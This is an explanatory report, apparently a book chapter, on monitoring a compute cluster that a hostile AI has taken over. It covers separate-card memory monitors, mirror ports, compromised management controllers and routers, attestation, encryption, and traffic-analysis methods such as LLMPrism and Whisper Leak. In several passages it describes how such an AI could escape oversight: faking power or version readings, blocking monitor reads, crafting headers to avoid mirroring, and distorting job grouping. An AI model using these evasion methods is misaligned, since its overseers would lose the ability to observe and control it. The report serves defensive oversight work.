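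In a 2014 review of such systems, Jain and colleagues asked whether outside interpretation can be trusted when the kernel is hostile. They concluded that much of the progress since Livewire had come from trusting the observed kernel again, at least to keep its data in the expected form. That assumption may be reasonable for a rootkit that changes a few parts of Linux, but it is a poor one for a kernel that the intruder wrote from scratch.

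Introspection also requires a hypervisor under the operating system. Cloud providers already run one under the virtual machines they rent out. In conman's cluster, the foreign operating system runs directly on the hardware, and the staff could not normally put a hypervisor beneath it without a restart.

### Reading memory from a separate card

A card in an expansion slot can read a server's memory without a hypervisor. Network and storage cards routinely access memory directly, so the processor doesn't have to copy each byte. In *Copilot*, Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) used this ability to build a monitor that needed no changes to the server's software and that they expected to work even if the kernel was thoroughly compromised.

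A patent application by Arbaugh, Petroni and colleagues describes a monitor built as a small computer on an add-in card. It reads selected structures from the server's memory, calculates a checksum of each and compares the result with the expected value. If they differ, it sends an error report. Suitable structures include the kernel's code, which should stay the same while the server runs.

Petroni and colleagues reported that Copilot detected 12 real rootkits, each within 30 seconds of installation, and slowed the server by less than 1%. Like Livewire's designers, they tested their own system. As with polling a management controller, a change that lasts only a few seconds may go undetected, and checksums are little use for data that changes constantly, such as the list of running programs. The staff would have no expected checksums for conman's foreign kernel. They could take checksums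 now and look for later changes, but the AI is already in control, so they would be using its present kernel as the standard.

Later monitors used other kinds of separate processor. *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, used a coprocessor that Intel builds into its platforms, so the server needs no extra card. Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018), at HP Labs and CentraleSupélec, addressed the semantic gap by adding instructions to the monitored firmware that report its behaviour to an isolated processor, which then has less to interpret. This suits a manufacturer that wants to protect its own firmware, but an observer cannot rely on a hostile operating system to report its own behaviour.

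Network cards can now run detectors themselves. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, 2024) describes cards with general-purpose processors and an operating system, such as Ubuntu Linux, that is independent of the server's. Operators use them to take networking, storage and security work off the server's main processors. The firewall maker Palo Alto Networks already runs some of its functions on these cards.

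If every node in the invented cluster had such a card, each card could inspect its node's traffic without the packet loss of an oversubscribed mirror port. But each card would have to keep up with up to 50 Gb/s, counting both directions.

A card of this type can also inspect memory, as Copilot did. NVIDIA offers software called DOCA Argus for this purpose in AI servers. At 25 GB/s, copying all of node 5's memory would take about 20 seconds, compared with more than an hour through the management controller. But the transfer would compete with the node's own traffic, so a detector would normally read only selected parts of memory.

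The operating system may also be able to block these reads. Modern servers have a unit called an IOMMU that limits which parts of memory each card may access, and the operating system normally sets those limits. A hostile operating system could deny the card access to the relevant pages, unless the owner has taken that control away from it. NVIDIA makes both the card and the detector, so an operator who wants to rely on them against a hostile system should look for an independent test using a kernel designed to hide from the card.

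## Operators' tools facing an adversary: compromised switches and controllers, from 2013

Mirror ports, management controllers, and detectors on network cards or in storage arrays are only as trustworthy as the devices that run them. Engineers built this equipment for owners who trust their colleagues and want to find faults. Since 2013, researchers and intruders have repeatedly shown that someone can use it to mislead the owner.

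### What operators assume and what an observer needs

An observer of a hostile cluster needs more from port mirroring than an operator does. An operator usually mirrors a port to find out why an application is slow. The operator can rerun the test if the switch drops some of the copies, and can turn mirroring off if it slows real traffic. The nodes also aren't set up to hide the cause of the problem.

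| What operators assume | Where the tools depend on it | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The node cooperates | The controller accepts log entries and some readings from the node's software | Readings from elsewhere, and a recorder that survives hostile input |
| Administrators are trustworthy | One password may be enough to end a mirror session, delete a snapshot or clear a log | Separate authority over the copies, and records that nobody can alter unnoticed |
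| Service matters more than records | A congested switch drops copies, and a full array may discard a snapshot | Complete records |
| Some loss is tolerable | A switch's drop counter may not give the number of lost copies | The time and size of every gap |

Loss is much more serious when somebody can cause it on purpose. Suppose a program on node 5 sends a message of 12 frames. If switch A drops 1% of its copies at random, the recorder has an 89% chance of getting all 12. If all 32 nodes on the switch send at full speed at that moment, the mirror port can pass on only one copy in eight. The recorder then has about a one in 69 billion chance of getting all 12 and a 20% chance of getting none.

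The recorder can at least measure how many frames it is missing by comparing its own count with the switch's port counters. If the switch counted 10,000,000 frames from node 5 in an hour and the recorder has 9,940,000, then 60,000 are missing. This works only if the switch reports the true counts.

The recorder can protect its records by adding to each entry a cryptographic checksum of the entry before it. An intruder who changes entry 500 then has to change every later checksum too. If a person outside the cluster writes down the latest checksum every hour, the intruder cannot change an earlier hour's entries unnoticed. The checksums do not detect a reading that was already false when it reached the recorder.

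A recorder also has to process data that an enemy may have written. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes this problem in management controllers. A controller queries parts such as network cards, power supplies and GPUs for information about themselves, and each part supplies the lengths and counts in its own reply. Moore found software that can overrun its memory while reading these replies, so a malicious part could attack the controller. A recorder is safer if it only stores the raw bytes and leaves their interpretation to a separate machine that the observer can do without.

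An attacker may also disable a device. According to GCVE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-7254* (2026), anyone who could reach IBM's OpenBMC controller firmware over the network could put it out of service without a password. The flaw affected versions FW1110.00 to FW1110.11.

### The IPMI studies of 2013

In 2013 the security researcher Dan Farmer published studies of IPMI, the common interface to management controllers. The security company Rapid7 (2013) documented his findings and added some of its own. One weakness is in the login procedure of the IPMI 2.0 standard itself, which gives outsiders data that can help them work out a password, so it affected every controller that followed the standard.

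Rapid7 also listed the default passwords of controllers from HP, Dell, IBM, Fujitsu, Supermicro, Oracle and ASUS. Only HP gave each controller a random password at the factory. US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, issued an alert on 26 July 2013. According to Moore, a census that Bonkoski, Bielawski and Halderman published that year found 100,000 controllers exposed to the internet, about 40% of them vulnerable.

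The login procedure is still in use, and a manufacturer cannot fix it without departing from the standard. The exact number of vulnerable controllers is uncertain, but the three estimates here are all in the tens of thousands. Moore's slides from 2026 list 40,634 internet addresses that answered IPMI requests, 24,129 (59%) of which gave out the data. TechSpot, reporting on the same research, put the number of vulnerable controllers as high as 75,000. Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) cites researchers at the company Lava, who counted more than 36,000.

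These figures come from controllers that careless owners left open to the internet, so they do not describe a cluster with a well-kept management network. Moore's scan inside corporate networks is more relevant. According to TechSpot, it covered 126,761 controllers, and nearly 29% had at least one critical vulnerability.

### iLOBleed, an implant in iLO 4

On 28 December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malicious software, which it named iLOBleed, hidden in the firmware of HP's iLO 4. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* says that attackers had used it to wipe the servers of Iranian organisations. Amnpardaz first saw it in 2020, and only in Iran, according to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*.

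When an administrator tried to install new firmware, the iLOBleed implant blocked the update and reported that it had succeeded. According to the firmware security company Eclypsium, a mistake on the login page gave the implant away. The page showed version 2.55 but still had the design of version 2.30.

HPE replied in a bulletin of 6 January 2022 (copied in BugZero, 2022) that the underlying flaw affected iLO 4 but not iLO 2, 3 or 5, and that it had disclosed and patched the flaw in 2017. *DIVD-2021-00039* (Hulshof, 2021), a notice from a Dutch institute that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, instead lists "iLO4 and earlier versions" as affected and gives 2.79 as the latest patch. HPE's list is probably more reliable because the company knows its own firmware, though it also has an interest in naming few affected versions.

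HPE's reply is reasonable for customers who had installed the 2017 update, but less help to anyone who had not. On a controller that was already infected, a late update would have appeared to work while changing nothing, and the implant would have supplied the version number to any administrator who checked afterwards.

Most of what is known about the case comes from Amnpardaz. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* notes that nobody had released further information about the victims and that it was unclear who was behind the attacks.

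The false version number matters more to an observer than the wiping, because an implant that can fake one value can presumably fake a power reading too. For example, the controllers of nodes 9 to 24, which fill one rack, might each report the idle value of 200 W, or 3,200 W in total. If a separate meter on the rack's power line shows 8,000 W, the controllers' readings are certainly wrong, and all 16 nodes may be running at full load.

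### More controller flaws, 2025–2026

On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Eclypsium's podcast episode *BTS #54* calls it the first management-controller flaw on the list. Moore's timeline includes earlier attacks on controllers, such as the JungleSec ransomware of 2018.

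The flaw is in MegaRAC, controller firmware from the company AMI. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* (Goodin, 2025) gives the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10. Manufacturers that build MegaRAC into their products include AMD, Ampere Computing, ASRock, Arm, Gigabyte, Huawei, Nvidia, Supermicro and Qualcomm, according to TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk*. Only some vendors had issued patches when that article appeared. Each vendor releases its own update, so owners have to ask their server's maker which version is safe.

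Moore's 2026 research covered still more products. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from his company runZero, lists OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu as affected. Moore reports 123 confirmed findings, but runZero is withholding details of individual flaws until the makers have had time to respond. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own security team found 18 vulnerabilities in data-centre controller firmware and wrote nine working exploits.

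### Routers that worked for intruders

Routers connect separate networks. Like switches, they run a network operating system, so attacks on them say something about switches too.

IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (August 2025), a joint advisory from American and allied agencies, describes intruders who focused on telecommunications companies' large backbone routers and on provider-edge routers, which link those companies to their customers. They targeted more than one router model and software version, and used the routers' own mirroring functions to collect traffic. Anyone with administrator rights on a device can use port mirroring to copy its traffic, and after a break-in that includes the intruder. Cisco Talos, Cisco's research group, has seen intruders limit their captures to particular addresses or protocols, which takes little capacity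 and is less likely to attract attention.

In 2026, the security company Sygnia described a more elaborate case involving a group it calls Fire Ant. Sygnia links the group to China, but not to any government agency. According to ThaiCERT's *Fire Ant Uses Cisco IOS XR Routers to Capture Traffic* (2026), the group targeted routers running Cisco's IOS XR operating system, the servers that check administrators' logins, and Linux machines used for management. Sygnia has not established how the group first got into the routers.

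The investigation began when analysts noticed an active tunnel, a connection that carries traffic inside other traffic, on one of the routers. CybersecAsia reports that neither the router's configuration nor its change history explained it. Sygnia then found malware that suppressed some of the router's logs and altered what administrators saw, The Tribune's *China-linked cyber group reportedly targets Cisco Routers* reports. The group sent traffic from several routers to outside servers and captured administrators' passwords as they logged in. Sygnia's Asaf Perlman told Cybersecurity Dive that the activity was "most consistent with long-term espionage".

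An administrator of such a router is in much the same position as conman's staff at the AI's command line. A list of mirror sessions proves little if an intruder controls what the router displays. The analysts made progress because two records inside the router did not match, and a more careful intruder might have made them match. A recorder on a tap outside the router would have received the tunnel's traffic whatever the router displayed.

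These intruders had considerable skill, but some routers can be compromised with much less. In July 2026, agencies from many countries warned about a campaign that has lasted more than a decade, which they attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service. IDM's *Global Warning on Russian Router Attacks* describes how the intruders looked for devices with default passwords for SNMP, a monitoring protocol, and had them send out their configuration files. A switch's configuration file normally includes its mirror sessions, so a thief could learn which ports the observer is copying.

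There is less evidence of attacks on switches inside data centres, but these switches do have security flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical Cisco Nexus 9000 Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Remote Attackers Run Code* (2026) describes one that would let an attacker without a password run programs on Cisco's Nexus 9000 data-centre switches with full administrator rights. Cisco patched it in September 2026, along with a group of flaws that affected every release of its IOS XR operating system.

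### Connections between the node and its controller

Diagrams of real management controllers show several connections to the production operating system, although AlexP wrote in 2019 that management interfaces have nothing to do with it. Moore lists five connections, and on some of them neither side authenticates the other.

The oldest is the channel through which a node's own software sends IPMI commands. In OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware, the controller by default treats anyone with full rights on the node as a controller administrator, who can create new controller accounts, without requiring a password. Moore found a similar arrangement in iLO 4, where HPE provides it as a feature. An operator who has forgotten the controller's password may find this useful, but an intruder who has taken over node 5 can use it too.

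Two common controller chips, the ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500, had a worse connection, through hardware bridges that let the node read and write all of the controller's memory. Researchers published this in January 2019, four months before AlexP's answer. Firmware can switch the bridges off, but according to Moore, makers kept shipping affected parts for years.

A controller with modified software can also sometimes reach data on its server that its normal commands never return. In 2019 researchers used a modified iLO 4 to read encryption keys from the memory of a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. The server's operating system could not detect the reading. The controller could reach only a 16-megabyte window of the server's memory, and 512 gigabytes is about 32,000 times that size.

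Some controllers can also move from their own network socket to one shared with the node. Moore reports that an IPMI command can make this change, and that Dell, Lenovo and Cisco require administrator rights for it while Huawei accepts a lower privilege level. Even a controller with its own socket may have an internal network link to the node. Traffic on that link never passes through a switch, so neither a firewall nor a mirror port can catch it.

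### One account for everything

Intruders often look for the machine that controls the others. Cisco Talos reports attacks on login servers, management servers and jump hosts, the machines administrators use to connect to the rest.

In a case described by Google Cloud, an intruder gained full rights on Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Manager, which directs an organisation's network from one place. The intruder then deleted the malicious files, reversed the configuration changes and ran a script to make sure no traces remained. An hourly copy of the configuration might have caught the changes, but only if the intruder had left them in place long enough to be copied and could not reach the copies.

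Software that installs operating systems on servers can create a shorter path to their management controllers. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, which installs systems in many private clouds. A user with permission to install a system on a node was supposed to control only that node, but could also send commands to the management controller that reports on it. The flaw affected Ironic from version 22.1.0, and the developers fixed it in 29.0.6, 32.0.2, 35.0.2 and 37.0.1 for the different release lines.

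### Separate networks and passwords

In June 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published guidance on hardening management controllers. They advised owners to change default passwords, isolate the controllers on their own network, install updates and check the firmware for unexpected changes. That month, CISA also ordered federal agencies to take management interfaces off the public internet within 14 days of finding them there.

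The guidance would stop many of the simpler attacks. But the isolated network is often a VLAN, which stays separate only as long as the switches enforce it, so an intruder who controls a switch can connect the VLAN to the network that carries the nodes' traffic. Using separate switches and cables for management avoids this problem but leaves the connections inside each server.

According to TechSpot, Moore therefore recommends blocking the node's access to its controller and disabling IPMI where possible. He also advises giving each controller an isolated network connection. If the 64 controllers of the invented cluster share one network, an intruder in one can try to attack the other 63. With isolation, each can contact only the management server, which then becomes the main target and should not share accounts or passwords with the nodes.

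Even a random password may be too short. HP was ahead of the other makers in 2013, but Moore now calls its eight-character factory passwords the weakest of the approaches he compared. If all eight characters are digits, there are only 100 million possible passwords.

With separation, operators lose tools that run on the node and manage the controller directly. They also have to look after two sets of accounts, which would be hard for conman's small staff.

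### Signed firmware, roots of trust and attestation

A maker can sign its firmware with a private key. Before installing an update, the controller uses the matching public key to check that the maker signed it and that nobody has changed it since. An intruder who has already modified the controller can remove this check, so some designs add a hardware root of trust, which is a small piece of code or a separate chip that the controller's own software cannot change. The root of trust checks the first piece of firmware at each start, and that piece checks the next.

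Signed firmware can still contain mistakes, and an attacker may install an older signed version with a known flaw unless the device blocks downgrades. TechSpot reports that some controllers from Supermicro, H3C and Dell had unsigned firmware or firmware that attackers could modify. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes two flaws in Supermicro controllers, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. Researchers at the company Binarly found them while examining Supermicro's patch for an earlier flaw and the surrounding code, and named AI data centres among the places at risk.

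Attestation lets the observer check from another machine which firmware a device has started. The device calculates a checksum of each piece of firmware before running it and stores the result in a protected chip. The observer's machine sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the checksums, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The observer then compares the checksums with the maker's values. The random number prevents an infected device from reusing an answer from before the infection.

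This would probably have exposed iLOBleed, because a false version number on a web page does not change a checksum in a protected chip. But the checksums describe only what the device loaded when it started, so they may stay the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running program.

TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported in October 2026 that researchers from Anthropic and Google had found a flaw in EDK II, a toolkit that many makers use to build servers' startup firmware. It reported no known attacks using the flaw. The faulty driver helps a server start over a network and may be part of properly signed firmware. According to TecnoAndroid's *Firmware UEFI, falla nascosta da 16 anni espone i server*, signature checks cannot stop the attack directly, and the stored checksums may not reveal a temporary change in memory. Not every server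 is exposed, but nodes without disks have to start over a network, so some clusters may be more exposed than an ordinary office server.

Attestation also requires the observer to trust the maker of the protected chip and to have a list of good checksums. Two rival parties that have to agree on the readings may not both trust the same maker, so some researchers have proposed monitoring that does not depend on a processor everyone trusts.

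### The two assumptions of the 2019 answer

AlexP's claim in *Externally monitoring CPU/SSD activity without software access* that the switches "cannot be taken over" is wrong as a general rule. Fire Ant ran malware made for a network operating system, and the Nexus 9000 flaw would have let an attacker run programs on a data-centre switch. Such devices are not too obscure for an AI either. Moore used language models for much of his controller research, and they processed 38 billion tokens (pieces of text) in one month. The work also included tests on nine physical servers and 396 failed experiments, and people directed it. conman's AI has no such people, but it is supposed to be far more capable than Moore's models.

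A narrower version of the claim is reasonable. The switch's chip forwards most of a node's frames without passing them to the switch's operating system. If the nodes cannot reach the switch's login or management functions, and its administrators use accounts that exist nowhere else, the AI has to find a flaw in how the operating system handles the few messages it does process, which is possible but much harder than stealing a password. The observer can also compare the mirror with a tap on a few cables. If the two records differ by more than congestion explains, something is wrong with the switch.

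The claim about management interfaces is harder to defend because of the connections inside each server. If the machines that conman's AI has taken over include the management servers, it can probably also reach the controllers over their segregated network. The staff should trust a controller's power reading no more than the AI's command line until a meter on the rack's power line confirms the reading.

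## Encryption and accelerator links: what the copies stopped showing, from 2013

Even if nobody has tampered with the switch or the storage array, the observer can't read the copied data if the nodes encrypt what they send and store. Stoll could follow his intruder's commands because they crossed the line as plain text. Much of the traffic inside and between data centres was still plain text in 2013, when newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. Some of them described how the agency and its British partner copied traffic from the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, much as an observer with a tap would. The companies responded by encrypting those connections, and encryption has since spread to traffic within data centres. Meanwhile, AI clusters have moved much of their data to links that don't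 pass through an Ethernet switch and disks that aren't part of a storage array.

### Who holds the keys to the traffic

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web pages, is the usual way to encrypt a connection. The two computers first exchange a few messages, called the handshake, to agree on a session key, then use that key to encrypt what they send. A recording of the traffic still shows the endpoints, sizes and times of the messages, but not their contents.

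In many data centres, a customer's browser sets up a TLS connection with a gateway, which decrypts each request using keys held by its operator and passes it to a node as plain text. An observer can read the requests from a mirror port between the gateway and the nodes, but this covers only traffic to and from the outside world.

When two nodes encrypt the traffic between them, only those nodes hold the keys, so an observer can't read the traffic from anywhere on the network. Some operators instead encrypt the traffic on each cable separately, with a standard called MACsec. The switch then holds a key for each cable and decrypts every frame on arrival, so its mirror port normally provides readable copies, while a passive tap on the cable, usually the better source, records encrypted ones.

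### Reading TLS 1.3 traffic

Companies used to read their own encrypted traffic by giving monitoring devices a copy of the server's private key. In the older form of TLS 1.2, the client encrypted a secret with the server's public key, and anyone with the matching private key, including a thief, could recover that secret from a recording and decrypt the traffic. NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3* (2024) explains that a monitoring device with a copy of this long-term key could decrypt past, present and future traffic for as long as the key was in use.

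TLS 1.3, published in 2018, blocks this method by default. Its handshake uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In an example with unrealistically small numbers, both sides know the numbers 5 and 23. The client picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 8. The server picks 15 and sends 19, calculated in the same way. The client then raises 19 to the power of 6, the server raises 8 to the power of 15, and both get the remainder 2, from which they derive the session key. Someone recording the traffic has 8 and 19, but with numbers of realistic size they cannot work out either secret. Both sides pick new secrets for each connection and delete them afterwards, so someone who later steals the server's long-term key cannot decrypt old recordings, a property called forward secrecy.

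TLS 1.3 also stopped companies from reading their own recorded traffic. Within months, the European standards body ETSI responded with *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018), which defines a variant of the protocol for company networks and data centres in which an administrator installs the server's Diffie-Hellman keys or manages them centrally. NIST looked for methods that leave TLS 1.3 unchanged, and published its final guide in September 2025 (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2025).

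NIST's *Build Implementation* describes the laboratory versions. In one, a key server generates a Diffie-Hellman key pair before each period begins and sends it to both the TLS server and the decryption device. In the example above, the device would already have the number 15, take the 8 from the recorded handshake and calculate 2. In another version, an agent on the TLS server captures every session key and exports it. This works with any version of TLS, but each connection adds another key to store. Neither method alters the traffic, which the laboratory copied using port mirroring on a virtual switch.

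The last method puts a device called a middlebox in the path. It holds the server's certificate and private key, terminates the client's TLS connection, reads the contents, and encrypts them again in a second connection to the server.

NIST argues that network data matters most when one of the communicating machines is compromised, because that machine may not report what happened. Yet both methods that use port mirroring depend on an agent on the TLS server. They still work if an intruder controls only the client, but an intruder who controls the cluster controls both ends of most connections. A compromised server could then use its own key instead of the one it received. The observer would notice, because the server's half of the key exchange crosses the network unencrypted and would not match the expected value. A node could also encrypt a file before sending it over TLS, in which case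 even the middlebox would find only encrypted data inside the connection.

The methods suit the purpose NIST built them for, a company monitoring servers it controls. The laboratory tested them with web, database and mail servers. In any case, conman's staff could not install a middlebox without interrupting a connection.

### Volumes encrypted by the array or by the server

An array can encrypt data as it writes to its drives, mainly to protect the owner if a drive is stolen or carelessly discarded. The array, or a key server connected to it, holds the keys. The array decrypts every block it reads, so an examiner who attaches a snapshot gets the same contents as the node does.

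Linux and Windows can also encrypt a volume on the server, with the key in the node's memory. The array's copies are then unreadable, but the observer can still record which blocks change, when they change and how much the node writes. The usual disk encryption methods always turn the same contents in the same block into the same encrypted bytes. If an intruder replaces a program in place and later restores the original, successive snapshots will therefore show those blocks changing and then returning to their earlier bytes.

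| Encryption | Who holds the keys | What the observer gets from a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, as far as a gateway | The gateway's operator | Plain text behind the gateway; endpoints, sizes and times in front of it |
| Traffic, from node to node | The two nodes | Endpoints, sizes and times |
| Volume, by the array | The array or its key server | All blocks in readable form |
| Volume, by the server | The node | Encrypted blocks, and when each one changed |

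Staff who encrypted a Linux volume themselves before the compromise may still be able to read it after an intruder changes the password. The usual format stores the volume's master key on the volume, encrypted with a password. Changing the password normally leaves the master key the same, so staff can unlock the current data with the old password and an old snapshot. A hostile operating system can prevent this by re-encrypting the volume with a new master key, which means rewriting every block. Staff would notice 4 TB of writes on a node that normally writes far less, but they could not read the data.

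### Links between accelerators

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) transfers data directly between nodes' memory, bypassing the operating system. In AI clusters, the network card can read the data straight from an accelerator's memory. A mirror port still receives a copy, often in ordinary Ethernet frames. TLS usually runs in the software that RDMA bypasses, so much of this traffic has probably crossed the network unencrypted, but newer network cards can encrypt it in hardware.

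Accelerators also have their own links. NVIDIA's, called NVLink, connects the accelerators in a server, or all 72 in a rack in some recent systems, through special switches. NVIDIA rates it at 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) for each accelerator of its Blackwell generation and 3.6 TB/s for the next one, Rubin, counting both directions. Counted the same way, a 400 Gb/s network link carries 0.1 TB/s. If each accelerator in a Blackwell cluster has one such network link, a perfect recording of the network covers about 5% of the accelerators' capacity for exchanging data.

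*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares places to insert a tap. At chip level, a tap could go on an accelerator's connections to its memory or to other accelerators. These connections carry terabytes per second, NVLink is proprietary, and the memory sits in the same package as the chip, so the tap would have to replace or modify some of the most advanced parts in the machine. At server level, a tap could go on network cards, InfiniBand connections or switches, which carry on the order of 100 gigabytes per second and have more open specifications and a more modular design. The researchers expect server-level taps to be easier to build but to reveal less, perhaps too little for the checks they have in mind.

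Some accelerators support Confidential Computing, hardware features that keep a program's data encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine. Baker and colleagues warn that these accelerators may also encrypt what they send each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes encrypted links between components as an oversight tool, which could help verify which accelerators are connected and, if regulations allowed it, limit their number. A tap without the keys would record only encrypted data, so an overseer would depend on the chips for evidence.

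### Disks inside the servers

AI servers also keep much of their working data on fast internal drives. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight accelerators, has eight such drives of 3.84 TB each. A cluster of 128 of these servers, with 1,024 accelerators, has about 3.9 petabytes (PB) of storage that no array can mirror. Training jobs read their data from these drives repeatedly, but the network recording shows only the first transfer from shared storage.

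The long-term results usually still reach shared storage. A training job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, so that it can resume after a fault, and operators want that copy to survive the loss of a server. An observer of the storage array may therefore obtain a series of checkpoints without seeing the data that produced them. A hostile system can keep its checkpoints on the servers' internal drives instead, at the risk of losing work.

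### 184 petabytes an hour

Suppose each of the 1,024 accelerators has its own 400 Gb/s network link. At full speed they send

1,024 × 400 Gb/s = 409.6 terabits per second, or 51.2 TB/s.

This is 256 times what the 64-node cluster with 25 Gb/s links can send. In an hour it comes to about 184 PB, enough to fill 6,144 drives of 30 TB each, counting each message once, as it leaves the sender. Real jobs alternate between calculating and sending, but even at 10% load the observer would need more than 600 new drives every hour.

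Baker and colleagues reach a similar result for a single tap, which they estimate would fill a 1 TB drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds. They conclude that the observer would have to sample the data at random, process it immediately, or both.

The table compares several ways to reduce the recording. It assumes full load and frames of 4,096 bytes, since these networks usually allow frames larger than the ordinary 1,500 bytes. A flow record gives the endpoints, size, start time and duration of one transfer. The last row assumes that each accelerator starts 1,000 transfers per second and that each record takes 64 bytes.

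| What the recorder keeps | Data per hour | What the observer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 184 PB | Nothing |
| The first 128 bytes of each frame | 5.8 PB | Nearly all contents |
| One whole frame in 1,000, chosen at random | 184 TB | Most short messages |
| A 32-byte hash of each megabyte | 5.9 TB | All contents, unless someone supplies the original to compare |
| Flow records | 236 GB | All contents, and the timing of single frames |

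Random sampling is good at finding large transfers but often misses small ones. A one-megabyte message takes about 245 frames, so the recorder has a 22% chance of keeping at least one of them and practically no chance of keeping them all. A 4 TB theft would leave nearly a million frames in the sample.

A hash is a cryptographic checksum. If the operator later hands over a file and claims that node 5 sent it on Tuesday, the observer can calculate the file's hashes and compare them with the stored ones. Hashes save storage but not processing, because the equipment still has to read all 51.2 TB every second to calculate them.

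A switch can do some of the selection before it copies traffic. In *Enabling efficient application monitoring in cloud data centers using SDN*, Elsaadawy, Kemme and Younis (2019) used software switches that mirror only frames whose headers match a rule, and that can cut each copy to its first bytes. They note that the rules can match only on headers, and that the switch checks them while forwarding the real traffic, which may delay it. They wanted to measure application response times, so nobody was trying to avoid the rules. A hostile node that knows the rules can keep its frames from being mirrored by writing headers that do not match.

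### Training jobs in flow records

The smallest recording in the table still reveals a lot about AI training, because training jobs communicate in regular patterns. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used these patterns at Huawei Cloud, which rents out accelerators for training large language models (LLMs). Customers do not tell the company how they have set up their jobs, so its engineers had trouble finding out why a job was slow. The engineers already collected flow records through encapsulated mirroring.

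The LLMPrism system first groups accelerators that exchange data, since accelerators in different jobs normally don't need to. In a test on 2,880 accelerators, it found 19 separate jobs from one minute of records, and the researchers confirmed the result with the people running those jobs.

The system then infers how each job splits its work among accelerators. In data parallelism, groups of accelerators hold copies of the same model, process different data, and combine their results at the end of each training step in large transfers of varying size. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds a few layers of the model and passes small messages of constant size to the next. On five jobs of 1,024 accelerators each, LLMPrism distinguished the two kinds of connection with 96% accuracy from one minute of records, and with 100% accuracy after a correction that used the fact that data-parallel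 accelerators form closed groups.

Each step ends with a burst of data-parallel traffic, so an observer can also use the bursts to time the steps. For one job of 1,024 accelerators, the researchers compared the reconstructed timeline with measurements from inside the training software and found an error of no more than 0.3%. An observer who found such a burst every 20 seconds from 2:00 to 5:00 would know that the job had completed about 540 steps. None of this requires reading the frames' contents, so encrypting them would make no difference as long as the endpoints and sizes remained visible.

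LLMPrism's accuracy figures come from its designers, who tested it on jobs run by Huawei's internal users. Those users were not hiding anything. Tensor parallelism, a third way of dividing the work, splits single calculations among accelerators. Its traffic usually stays within one server, so it doesn't appear in the records. To compensate, LLMPrism uses a map of which accelerators share a server and treats groups that occupy exactly the same servers as one job. It would therefore count two separate jobs as one if they used exactly the same servers. Users could also easily distort the grouping on purpose, because a single message between two jobs is enough for LLMPrism to merge them.

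A hostile system would find it harder to hide that training is happening at all. It could add false messages or vary the length of its steps, but either would slow the training, and hundreds of accelerators would still have to exchange large amounts of data repeatedly. The records do not show what the model is learning or what the model is for.

### Topics of encrypted conversations

The sizes and times of encrypted messages can sometimes reveal what they are about. Chatbots usually send an answer as they generate it, one token or a few at a time. TLS makes each piece longer by a constant amount, so its encrypted size reveals the length of the original. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) at Microsoft tested whether sizes and times are enough to recognise the topic of a question.

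Researchers chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal, and wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help. They put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted answers. They then trained a classifier to identify the topic from packet sizes and timing, and tested it on wordings that were not in its training data.

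Their main measure averages the classifier's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% in this test. The paper's text says that 17 of the 28 models exceed 98%, but its results table shows only 13 at 98% or above, and the next four score between 97.1% and 97.8%. Sizes alone were enough for most models. Google's models scored 82 to 84% and Amazon's 71 to 78%, perhaps because some of them send many tokens at a time.

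The paper's most practically important claim is about rare topics. If only one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 models a spy could find 5 to 20% of those conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms. They caution that this is an extrapolation, but they should emphasize it more. The lower values in their table fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated questions, so "100%" means that none of those questions caused a false alarm. A single false alarm would have cut the projected precision at 50% recall from 100% to 10.5%. If the true false alarm rate were one in 1,000, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing none in the test. At that rate, with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering, a spy who found a fifth of the money-laundering conversations would have about 50 false alarms for every correct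 one.

The study covered only one topic and single questions, so it does not measure how well the method works on long conversations or on many topics at once. More training data improved the results for the one model the researchers tested this on. They collected all their data before the providers responded. OpenAI and xAI changed their services in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never answered.

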